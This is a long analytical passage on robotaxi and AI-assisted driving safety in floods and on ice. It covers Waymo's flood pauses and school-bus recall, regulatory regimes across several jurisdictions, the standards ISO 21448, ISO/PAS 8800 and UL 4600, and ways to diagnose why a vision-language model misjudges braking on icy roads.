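Four days later, on Sunday 22 November, Waymo announced another pause for the Bay Area, this time before the storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday. Waymo cited public safety advice, exceptionally high tides and forecasts of severe storms. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

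### Why slow down but not stop?

In San Antonio, the car identified the water as a possible danger, so detection worked at least in part. The car then responded wrongly. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, and several explanations fit the public facts.

The system may have misjudged the depth. Sensors that detect the surface of muddy water can't easily measure how deep it is or whether the road beneath is still there. A car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in rain, so the system has to distinguish shallow water from deep water with incomplete information. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in May that Waymo was updating its software for detecting flooded roads, which suggests that detection also needed work.

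The system may also have treated stopping as dangerous. A stationary car on a fast road can be hit from behind. A simple planner might weigh the two risks like this:

**stop if p × C_water > C_stop**

Here p is the probability that the water is impassable, C_water is the harm from driving into impassable water, and C_stop is the expected harm from stopping in the lane. If C_water is 100 and p is 10%, the left side is 10. If C_stop is 2 on a quiet street and 20 on a fast road, the car stops on the quiet street but keeps driving on the fast road. These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not published its rule, but a rule like this would explain why the recall is limited to higher-speed roads.

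Two other Waymo recalls make this explanation more plausible, though they are only circumstantial evidence about flooding. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards or failed to recognize the zone. The 2025 school-bus recall also involved a wrong priority.

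Another possibility is a general rule to slow down on poor surfaces. That is sensible on ice, where halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But slowing down doesn't protect a car from deep or fast-flowing water, which can carry it away at any speed. A system that had learned to treat water as a slippery surface could slow down as intended and still drive into a flood when it should have stopped.

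Finally, the car may have detected the water too late. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 59 m to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1 s and a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.4. Waymo's wording, that the car "proceeded at reduced speed", suggests that it could have stopped, but the report doesn't give the car's speed, the distance at which it detected the water, or whether it asked a remote assistant for help.

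NHTSA's published recall documents do not mention a VLM, and no news report appears to blame one. The case is still relevant to proposals to use VLMs as hazard detectors, because if the fault lay in the decision to keep driving, a VLM that correctly labelled the road "flooded" would only have repeated what the system had already detected.

### What suspending service achieves

Suspending service keeps cars off flooded roads, so it protects people even when engineers have not found the fault. The company must act before the cars reach the water, though. The table shows what prompted the pauses. The December case comes from KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

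| Pause | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Official flash-flood warning |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Heavy rain, after a car had entered floodwater |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | A storm that had already left a car stuck |
| Four Texas cities, May 2026 | Forecast of severe weather |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Flooding already under way |
| Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | Forecasts, high tides and public safety advice |

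In San Antonio and Atlanta, Waymo paused service after a car was already in the water. In San Francisco on 18 November, streets were blocked in the morning and Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m., according to local reports. Forecasts were more useful when a large storm was approaching over several days.

Weather warnings cover whole districts, but a flood may affect only one underpass, because where water collects depends on drains, slopes and blocked gutters as well as rain. The Atlanta storm also shows the limit of waiting for an official warning. A company can pause service earlier, on weaker signs of rain, but it will then withdraw its cars on many days when no street floods. City officials welcomed the pause in November, when they wanted people to stay at home, but they might be less supportive of a pause every time it rained.

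Suspending service also leaves some risk that only a better response from the car can remove. Suppose a fleet would meet 100 flooded high-speed roads in a year, pauses prevent 90 of those encounters, and cars wrongly drive on in one in five of the remaining 10. Two cars would still enter the water. Those 10 encounters are also likely to involve sudden floods, where forecasts help least.

Timing is even harder with ice, because melted snow can refreeze on a clear night after the storm has passed, and a bridge can freeze while the roads around it stay wet. A rule based on storm warnings would miss both cases. Using temperature instead would catch more icy roads, but would keep cars off the road for much of a northern winter.

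### Waymo's winter programme

Waymo wants its cars to keep driving in winter. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that the company's system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. It also takes into account how other road users behave, and each car shares what it measures with the rest of the fleet in that city.

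This sensibly combines several sources of information about grip, but the page gives no figures for how often the system identifies ice correctly, how accurately it estimates friction or how much earlier it brakes. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the system would recognize black ice in time. According to Waymo's flood report, the car in San Antonio detected the danger and slowed down but still drove into it, which is a reason to ask for braking results separately.

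Waymo reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions in places such as Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. If one mile in a hundred had been icy, 50,000 miles would include only 500 miles on ice. Closed courses can make up for some of the missing experience, because engineers can create a loss of traction and repeat it. Waymo uses them, along with simulation, to prepare the system for rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. A simulated skid is useful only if the simulated grip is realistic, and Waymo doesn't explain how it checks this.

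Hunt (2026) described the following winter's tests for PhillyVoice in March. Waymo released footage from six locations, including a freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia and harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. The Philadelphia tests had a human driver on board. The improvements Waymo discussed concerned charging in the cold, the way cities clear snow, and snowbanks at pick-up points, but not braking on ice.

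Neither account shows whether Waymo was carrying passengers without a human driver on snow or ice in late 2026. The company plans to set rules for when its cars may operate in each city's winter conditions. It would therefore still rely partly on suspending service to protect against ice, even if the driving system works as described.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

A company that changes its software must also show that the change worked. This can be difficult even on dry roads in daylight, as Waymo's earlier recall over school buses shows.

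US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses and then drove past. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and moved it out of the way.

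Waymo wrote a fix, validated it and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, cameras on the city's school buses recorded more Waymo cars illegally passing the buses on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The Austin district's total for the school year had reached 24 violations.

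The district had also helped Waymo collect data in early December, in a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district official counted two or three more violations afterwards, which shows that a few hours with stationary buses did not quickly solve the problem. The violations don't prove that the cars had passed a test and then failed on the road, because Waymo described the session as a way to collect data on light patterns.

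In the January case, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its system prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the account in March 2026.

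The November fix may have worked as intended in that case, because the car stopped and drove on only after the assistant gave a wrong answer. The problem may also have had more than one cause from the start. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

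On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete. It will investigate their causes, but opening the query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

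Waymo's cars may have improved after the fix even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the following 12, the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.3. The public can't calculate the real rates because the total is marked confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

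In January 2026, Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, wrote that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. In November, Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

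Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but those months include the summer holiday, and a car can pass a stopped bus illegally without being cited. Waymo's recall report describes one such pass, in September 2025, which the company found through its own monitoring. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, before and after the fix.

The construction-zone recall raises a similar doubt. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that it began installing the software fix for that recall on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways on 25 June. In November, California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone. Waymo responded that there had been no injuries or collisions. It is unclear whether those three cars had the updated software.

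A company has far fewer chances to check a remedy for floods or ice than one for school buses. If Waymo's cars encountered 3,000 stopped school buses and passed none illegally, the company could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000, provided the encounters were independent and typical. If its cars encountered 30 flooded high-speed roads in a year and stopped correctly every time, the company could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 10, under the same assumptions.

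## What regulators and safety standards now require

US federal law lets a company put an automated driving system on the road without NHTSA's approval, and Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers when the company discovered that they could drive into floodwater. In the European Union, an authority must approve the system first. Under either set of rules, a car could enter service without anyone outside the company having measured how it brakes on ice.

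The table shows the rules as they stood in December 2026. The US, Californian, EU and Chinese rules were binding. The UN regulation was not yet in force, and the UK's full scheme was due to start in 2027.

| Regime | Who must show safety, and when | Must it declare operating conditions? | Does it specify a low-grip test? | What must it show about a learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturer certifies equipment before sale, but not driving ability | No general duty | No | Nothing specific |
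| California | Manufacturer, before the state grants a permit | Yes | No | Nothing specific |
| EU | Manufacturer, before an authority approves the system | Yes | Not in its main traffic scenarios | Inputs, software design and any continuous learning |
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer, before an authority approves the system | Yes | Relies little on fixed tests | Mainly whatever the safety case needs |
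| UK | Company behind the car, before authorisation | Yes | Not in the Act | Nothing specific in the Act |
| China | Manufacturer, before joining a road pilot | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA writes those standards, investigates vehicles and handles recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The standards cover equipment such as brakes and tyres, but none yet sets a minimum driving ability for automated systems.

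NHTSA began work on such a standard in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, the standard must be practicable and use objective terms. These conditions rule out a requirement that the system "understands ice", but a braking test on a surface with a stated friction coefficient (μ) could meet them.

For now, a company needs NHTSA's consent only if its vehicle does not meet an existing standard, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA can then grant an exemption with operating conditions, which could include staying off icy roads, and can change those conditions as the system develops. A robotaxi that meets all the equipment standards needs no exemption, so these conditions don't apply to it.

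In March, NHTSA also proposed exempting automated vehicles without manual controls from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters, because those standards exist to help a human driver see. In its notice, NHTSA mentions no equivalent rule for cameras, which snow and spray can also block.

Once a system is in service, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on these and on driver-assistance crashes had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

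A vision-language model that labels black ice as a wet road could go into service without any federal test on ice. If the car slid through an empty junction without hitting anything, there would be no crash to report. Even after a crash, investigators might blame the weather unless they checked which surface label the system had used.

Other federal proposals would add scrutiny, but none was itself a binding test. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposes a voluntary national review scheme. As of June 2026, numerous bills in Congress could create a federal framework (Inside Global Tech, 2026). In October, NHTSA also gave a UN group a paper whose possible chapters include safety cases and testing methods (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

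### California's permits

States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

California's 2018 deployment rules required manufacturers to identify common conditions in which their cars could not drive reliably. The examples included snow, fog, wet roads and, unusually for such rules, black ice. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring a safety case in the application as well.

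The 2018 rules named black ice, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to overlook, but they did not set a friction value or stopping distance that the car had to achieve. A manufacturer could state that its car was not designed to drive on black ice even if the car could not recognize it. California can restrict or suspend a permit when it finds a problem, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, but by then the cars are on the road.

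### European approval and the missing friction test

In the EU, a manufacturer must convince an approval authority that its system creates no unreasonable risk. The main rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The authority examines documents, makes spot checks and tests selected functions on a track and in real traffic. It also audits how the manufacturer manages safety. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

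The regulation requires the car to recognize the limits of its operational design domain. The listed conditions it must recognize include rain, snow, fog and light, but not ice or grip. The list is not exhaustive, and the manufacturer must separately describe the road conditions its system needs. The regulation mentions "ice packing" elsewhere, but this appears to mean ice building up on the vehicle, since it is listed with dust and water getting in.

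In its turning and crossing scenarios, the regulation assumes a dry road in good condition. It allows the automated car to rely on approaching drivers slowing by up to 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 s. That deceleration needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.31, so drivers on ice could not brake that hard.

The rule for emergency braking shows the problem more clearly. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above:

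**TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2**

Here v is the closing speed and β is the car's maximum deceleration, set at 6 m/s² for a car whose occupants wear seat belts. Emergency braking starts after a delay ρ of 0.1 s, and the brakes take 0.3 s (τ) to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s.

A deceleration of 6 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the maximum deceleration is about 1 m/s², and the same calculation gives 8.8 s. The regulation states that cars must meet its thresholds "independently of environmental conditions", but no car could do so on such ice by braking alone, whatever the closing speed.

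A manufacturer can depart from the regulation's values if it documents its assumptions and shows that the risk is still acceptable, or it can exclude ice from the operational design domain. If it excludes ice, the car must detect when it has left the domain and then stop safely. On black ice, the first sign may be a slipping tyre, and by then the car can no longer stop quickly.

An overall safety target could also hide poor safety on rare road surfaces. The regulation gives an indicative target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is on ice and the system causes one death per 100,000 hours there. Its death rate on ice would be 100 times the target, but these deaths would use up only a tenth of the overall allowance. The regulation therefore also requires evidence for each safety-relevant scenario, which helps only if the manufacturer has included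 ice among the scenarios.

The duties that might reveal a faulty VLM are general. The manufacturer must list every input, explain how each affects the car's behaviour and provide evidence of how it developed the software's logic. Explaining the effect of each input is much harder for a network with billions of parameters than for a conventional controller. If the system uses continuous learning, the manufacturer must also document how it processes the data, but this duty would not apply to a VLM whose weights stay fixed after training.

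The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little for now because it leaves cars mostly to vehicle-approval law. It does require the Commission to take the Act's rules for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

### Icy ramps and larger fleets

The EU has allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle, which limits how many people an undetected fault could affect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

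Such cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The tests include stopping for an object on a downward ramp, but the instructions for that test do not specify a slippery surface. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 35 m to stop on level ground with μ = 0.1. With the same friction on a one-in-ten downward ramp, it could not slow down at all. The authority can require extra tests under other conditions, so it would be sensible to add an icy ramp for an outdoor car park.

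### The UN rules: adopted by vote, not yet in force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of automated-driving rules that have different legal effects. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

The first is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't directly bind manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should begin a process to bring all or part of it into national law. A country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing.

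The second, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes law for the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is late January 2027. Individual countries can also decline to apply it.

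Both sets of rules require a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted them, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation sets no single performance threshold.

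This flexibility makes sense because vehicles work in very different places. A robotaxi in northern Finland needs strong evidence about ice, while a shuttle in a warm city may need almost none. But an authority could accept a weak argument about ice, because the rules do not rely on a fixed test that would expose it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party was reviewing a guidance document on the rules in September 2026. Guidance on low-grip evidence would help authorities ask similar questions about it.

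Rules for automated driving do not cover a VLM that only assists a human driver. Under the UN rule on driver assistance systems (available through EUR-Lex), such systems never replace the driver, who remains responsible for controlling the car. If the VLM missed black ice, the driver would still be legally expected to respond, even though they might not see the ice either.

### The United Kingdom and China

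The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to get government approval before use. A car must be able to drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances the approval covers. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and it can be a crime for that company to withhold or falsify important safety information.

The Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026, under separate permits, and to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

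Comparing cars with careful drivers could be useful on ice even without a fixed friction test. A careful driver who knows the temperature is below freezing slows down before a bridge, so a VLM-based system that ignored temperature would not meet that standard. But careful drivers also crash on black ice they cannot see, so a manufacturer might match the human crash rate with a system that still crashes on black ice. The usefulness of the comparison depends largely on whether the safety principles lead authorities to examine icy roads separately.

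China also requires approval before road use. A notice issued by four ministries in November 2023 lets manufacturers apply to test more highly automated cars in pilots on designated roads. They must describe the conditions in which the system works and pass a safety assessment. In December 2025, the government approved two models that could drive themselves in limited conditions, with a person required to take over when the car requested it.

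At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft global one, with additional and more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' account of the meeting does not mention low grip or VLMs, so it is unclear whether the additional provisions include a friction test.

### ISO 21448: black ice as known or unknown

Laws that require a safety case leave much of its content to the manufacturer, and technical standards help fill that gap. The three main standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The first, ISO 21448, was published in 2022 and covers hazards that can arise when no component is faulty, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality".

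For example, a VLM may label black ice "wet" even though the camera image is clear and the computer and brakes work correctly. In the standard's terms, the VLM's inability to recognize clear ice is a functional insufficiency, and the ice is the triggering condition that exposes it. Together they can make the car brake too late. The EU regulation uses nearly the same idea in its definition of operational safety, so EU manufacturers must address such hazards even if they do not use the standard.

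ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For a car that uses a VLM to label the road surface, the division might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The VLM recognizes snow and the car slows in time | The VLM labels black ice on a bridge "wet" |
| **Unknown** | An unusual kind of frost forms, but traffic is already crawling | Meltwater freezes across a shaded bend while the air is at 3 °C |

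A scenario is "known" only once the developer has identified it as a possible cause of failure. Black ice can therefore remain an unknown scenario even if the VLM correctly describes it as slippery.

Once the developer knows about ice on bridges, it can make the car slow down before every bridge in near-freezing weather, as Koopman and colleagues suggest. If tests on real ice showed that the car could then stop in the available distance, the scenario would no longer be classed as hazardous.

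This change would not help on the shaded bend, because there is no bridge and air at 3 °C might not trigger a warning even though the road has frozen. The developer has to search for such cases by studying crashes, varying conditions in simulation and driving in many winter locations. The aim of ISO 21448 is to make the remaining risk acceptably low. It does not require proof that no unknown hazards remain, which would be impossible.

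If the developer drives 30,000 km in winter without finding a new hazardous scenario, it can be 95% confident, under the same assumptions as in the school-bus example, that such scenarios occur less than once per 10,000 km. But this assumes that the developer would notice one. A car can mislabel black ice and still cross it safely because nothing makes it brake. Unless another instrument measures the grip, the developer may count that kilometre as safe.

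### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it turn the vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the AI component, manage the data used for training and testing, and build an argument that the component is safe enough. It also covers monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

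A developer might require a VLM that labels surfaces to recognize ice from 100 m away at night in a stated share of cases. The developer would then check whether the test data included enough clear ice, in enough places, with measured friction. This would expose a gap that high average accuracy could hide.

VLMs make the work on data harder. A carmaker that fine-tunes another company's model may not have access to the original training data, so it cannot easily tell whether the model does well on ice because it can generalize or because it is recalling similar images.

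UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. Koopman, whose work on dividing the operational design domain appears earlier, led its writing. The standard lists topics that a developer must consider, including machine learning and the operating environment, and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark for driving on ice or specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer could follow it and still produce a poor safety case, but if the case lacked evidence about ice, an assessor would have a clear basis for asking why.

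Developers also need a precise way to describe operating conditions, because "winter weather" could mean light snow or a sheet of ice. The standard *Road Vehicles* (iTeh Standards) sets requirements for a structured list of these conditions, which developers can use in a safety case. BSI's *PAS 1883* (2020), a British specification for the same purpose, states that following it does not exempt a company from the law.

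### Approval first or enforcement later?

The main argument for requiring approval before use is that passengers and other road users should not be the first to discover a serious fault. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one mistake about ice could affect thousands of cars on the same morning. An authority can also demand evidence that a company would not publish.

Supporters of self-certification reply that regulators cannot foresee every fault and may delay cars that would prevent crashes. The system also keeps changing after it is approved. NHTSA found that setting fixed conditions for the whole life of an exempted automated vehicle was often impractical, because the vehicle's abilities and operating area changed. Enforcing rules once cars are on the road lets regulators learn from real driving, and companies can often correct software across the whole fleet within days.

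Both approaches work better for some faults than for others. Suppose an authority makes a car stop 30 times on ice. The test has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure if the car fails one time in ten, but only a 3% chance if it fails one time in 1,000. A fleet that braked on ice 10,000 times in a winter would fail about 1,000 times at the higher rate and about 10 times at the lower one.

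A modest test before approval could prevent a great deal of harm from a common fault, but a rare fault is more likely to be found once vehicles are on the road. This is a good reason to use both methods, as the EU does by requiring approval and then reports from vehicles in service. However, 30 stops on dry asphalt would not show whether a VLM fails on ice, and crash reports would come too late to help the first people affected.

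## What a failure would imply and what evidence would justify trust

Suppose an examiner gives a VLM the earlier example on ice, in which a car is travelling at 72 km/h, a stopped car is 60 m ahead, and the friction coefficient, μ, is 0.1. The VLM answers "no collision", although the car would hit the stopped car at about 65 km/h. Engineers need to know what caused the error before they can fix it, and the answer alone doesn't show that.

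### Four causes of the same wrong answer

| Cause | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not recognize the ice | The forecast becomes correct when the question states that the road is icy | More images of ice in training, or a better camera |
| The model did not know how ice affects braking | Without an image, it gives a wrong friction coefficient or braking distance for ice | Training on friction, or a table of values outside the model |
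| The model knew this but did not use it | It answers those questions correctly but still forecasts a safe stop when told that the road is icy | Separate software for the calculation |
| The image did not show the ice | Neither people nor specially trained networks can tell matching icy and ice-free images apart | Other sensors, or a lower speed when ice is likely |

An examiner can separate most of these causes by extending the earlier test, which adds one piece of information at a time. The next table gives invented results for 100 icy scenes in which the correct forecast is always a collision.

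| What the model receives | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|
| The image | 60 |
| The image and the words "the road is icy" | 35 |
| All of that and μ = 0.1 | 20 |
| All of that and a braking distance of 204 m | 5 |

In 25 scenes, the model forecast correctly once it was told about the ice, so it had probably failed to recognize the ice. In another 15, it also needed the value of μ. Asking it separately for the μ of ice would show whether it lacked the value or failed to apply it. In 15 more, it was given μ but still needed the braking distance to forecast correctly. In the last five, it only had to compare 204 m with 60 m and still got the answer wrong.

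The 25 recognition failures may include some images in which nobody could have seen the ice. To find out, the examiner could mix the 25 images with similar ones of ice-free roads and show the full set to experienced winter drivers and to a network trained on friction readings. If neither could pick out the ice in ten of the images, more training images would probably not help the VLM with those ten. The result would be strong evidence that the ten images contain no visible sign of ice, but not proof, because a better network might still find one.

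The wording of the question can also cause a wrong answer. Gangisetty and colleagues found that some models tend to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the image shows. On their weather questions, SmolVLM was right 86% of the time when the correct answer was "no" but only 44% of the time when it was "yes". If SmolVLM answered "no" to "will the car hit the obstacle?", the answer might reflect this bias. The examiner should also ask "will the car stop in time?" and check that the two answers are consistent. The second question should avoid the word "not", because five of the six models scored only 37% to 52% on negated questions.

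In the same study, Qwen2.5-VL seems to have failed to use what it perceived. At junctions, it and InternVL3 both answered about 87% of the perception questions correctly, but on questions about hazards Qwen2.5-VL scored 57% and InternVL3 scored 81%. However, the gap could come from perception, because the hazard questions may have needed finer visual detail than the perception questions tested.

Adding snow to a clear scene changed the six models' answers in only 26% of pairs, less often than adding fog or rain did. An unchanged answer could mean that the model failed to detect the snow, detected it but didn't use it, or correctly predicted that it would make no difference. Gangisetty and colleagues asked some of the models to explain a sample of their failures, but adding information step by step is a better test because it shows which information changes the forecast.

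### From one failure to other conditions

The cause of a failure on ice determines what it implies for other surfaces. If the model missed clear ice because it looked like dry asphalt, the failure is weak evidence about packed snow, which is easy to see. If the model was told that the friction coefficient (μ) was 0.1 and still forecast a safe stop, engineers should expect wrong forecasts on snow, slush and wet leaves too, until tests show otherwise. Floodwater needs its own tests in either case, because a car that brakes early enough on ice may still drive into deep water.

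A model that was right 95% of the time on dry asphalt will probably do about as well on similar dry roads, even if it makes a wrong forecast on ice. But the failure on ice raises doubts about why it was right on dry roads. If it was recalling the usual outcome, as *QuantiPhy* suggests models often do, it will fail whenever something makes the stop longer than usual.

An examiner can check this without testing on ice. On dry asphalt, the car in the example stops in 46 m from 72 km/h, but from 90 km/h it needs 65 m and hits the obstacle. A model that predicts a safe stop at both speeds does not account for speed properly, so its high score on ordinary dry roads is a poor guide to its performance on unusual ones.

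A single answer from the VLM, right or wrong, also doesn't show whether the whole car is safe, because the VLM is only one part of it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator and uses a radar and a learned image detector, not a VLM. In each of 25 simulated scenarios, the system detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of those two, the pedestrian started only 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h.

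SMIRK also shows why success on dry roads may not carry over to ice. It can brake only when a collision is less than 4 s away. At its top speed of 70 km/h, it can stop in time for a stationary pedestrian only if μ is at least about 0.25. With μ = 0.1, the car would have to start braking 9.9 s before impact. This is not a fault in SMIRK's intended use, which is limited to clear daytime weather. But if its developers extended it to icy roads, it would brake too late at that speed even if it detected every pedestrian.

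### How an average hides the ice

Suppose a detector misses 5% of hazards on ordinary roads and 60% on ice, and 1% of all the hazards it meets are on ice. These figures are invented. Its overall miss rate is:

**0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 5.55%**

A detector that worked as well on ice as elsewhere would miss 5% of hazards, or an expected 50 in a test with 1,000 hazards. The fault on ice would add only five or six misses, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

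The overall miss rate can fall while the detector gets worse on ice. If an update reduced misses on ordinary roads to 4% but made the detector miss every hazard on ice, the overall rate would fall to 4.96%. The overall rate also depends on where the cars drive. Where 30% of hazards are on ice, the original detector would miss 21.5% of all hazards.

In a real example from SMIRK's results, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians in one test set but only 78% of those who were partly hidden. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in 0.6% of the images but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. Borg and colleagues found this because they reported separate results for groups such as hidden, distant and running pedestrians.

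Averages can also make a benefit look more general than it is. Tetteh and Fleming tested three levels of map difficulty. Adding CLIP reduced the average catastrophe rate across all three from 35% to 31%, but only the medium maps showed a clear benefit.

A developer should set a maximum miss rate for ice and test ice separately from other surfaces. Even "ice" may be too broad a category, since a detector could do well on thick white ice but miss nearly all black ice.

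### Human drivers and other safeguards

A developer could rightly reply that people crash on ice too. Ojala and Alamikkotervo cite studies which found that winter road conditions have an immense effect on accident rates. The developer's point is a good reason not to demand perfection. If a system crashed less often than careful drivers on the same icy roads, banning it because it sometimes crashed would leave people in more danger.

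However, the comparison has to be on the same roads in the same conditions. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million km on ordinary roads and 10 on ice, while an automated system has 1 and 30. If 1% of driving is on ice, the system has 1.29 crashes per million km overall and human drivers have 2.08. The system would be safer on average but three times as dangerous as human drivers on ice. These figures would justify using it on ordinary roads but not on icy ones, provided it could detect when to stop driving.

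People also adapt in ways that a simple comparison of crash rates can miss. Many stay home when roads are icy, and those who drive may slow down after feeling the car slip or seeing another slide. A fair comparison would therefore give the system and the human driver the same forecast, thermometer reading and chance to postpone the journey. A crash on black ice that neither could have expected is weak evidence against the system, much weaker than a failure to account for a temperature of −3 °C before a wet bridge.

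Other safeguards might catch the VLM's errors, but how much they help depends on how often they miss the same hazards. Suppose the VLM misses 60% of hazards on ice and a backup misses 10% of hazards across all roads. Both would miss 6% of hazards on ice if the backup also missed 10% of those the VLM missed there, but 48% if it missed 80% of them.

On ice, the VLM and its safeguards are likely to fail together. Hariharan and colleagues report that existing emergency braking systems assume dry-road friction, so such a system might detect the stopped car and still brake too late. Anti-lock brakes help a driver steer while braking, but they cannot increase the road's grip. The most helpful safeguard would be to slow down before reaching the ice. A developer who relies on safeguards should show that they work when conditions such as ice cause the VLM to make mistakes.

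### Building a safety case for icy roads

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a six-stage method for this kind of work: deciding what the safety case covers, setting requirements for the learned component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it in the whole system. Developers may repeat stages, for example when tests show that the model fails a requirement in some conditions.

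Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and produced the 34 documents and sets of results that AMLAS calls for. SMIRK operates only in a simulator, on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A safety case for real icy roads would need far more evidence.

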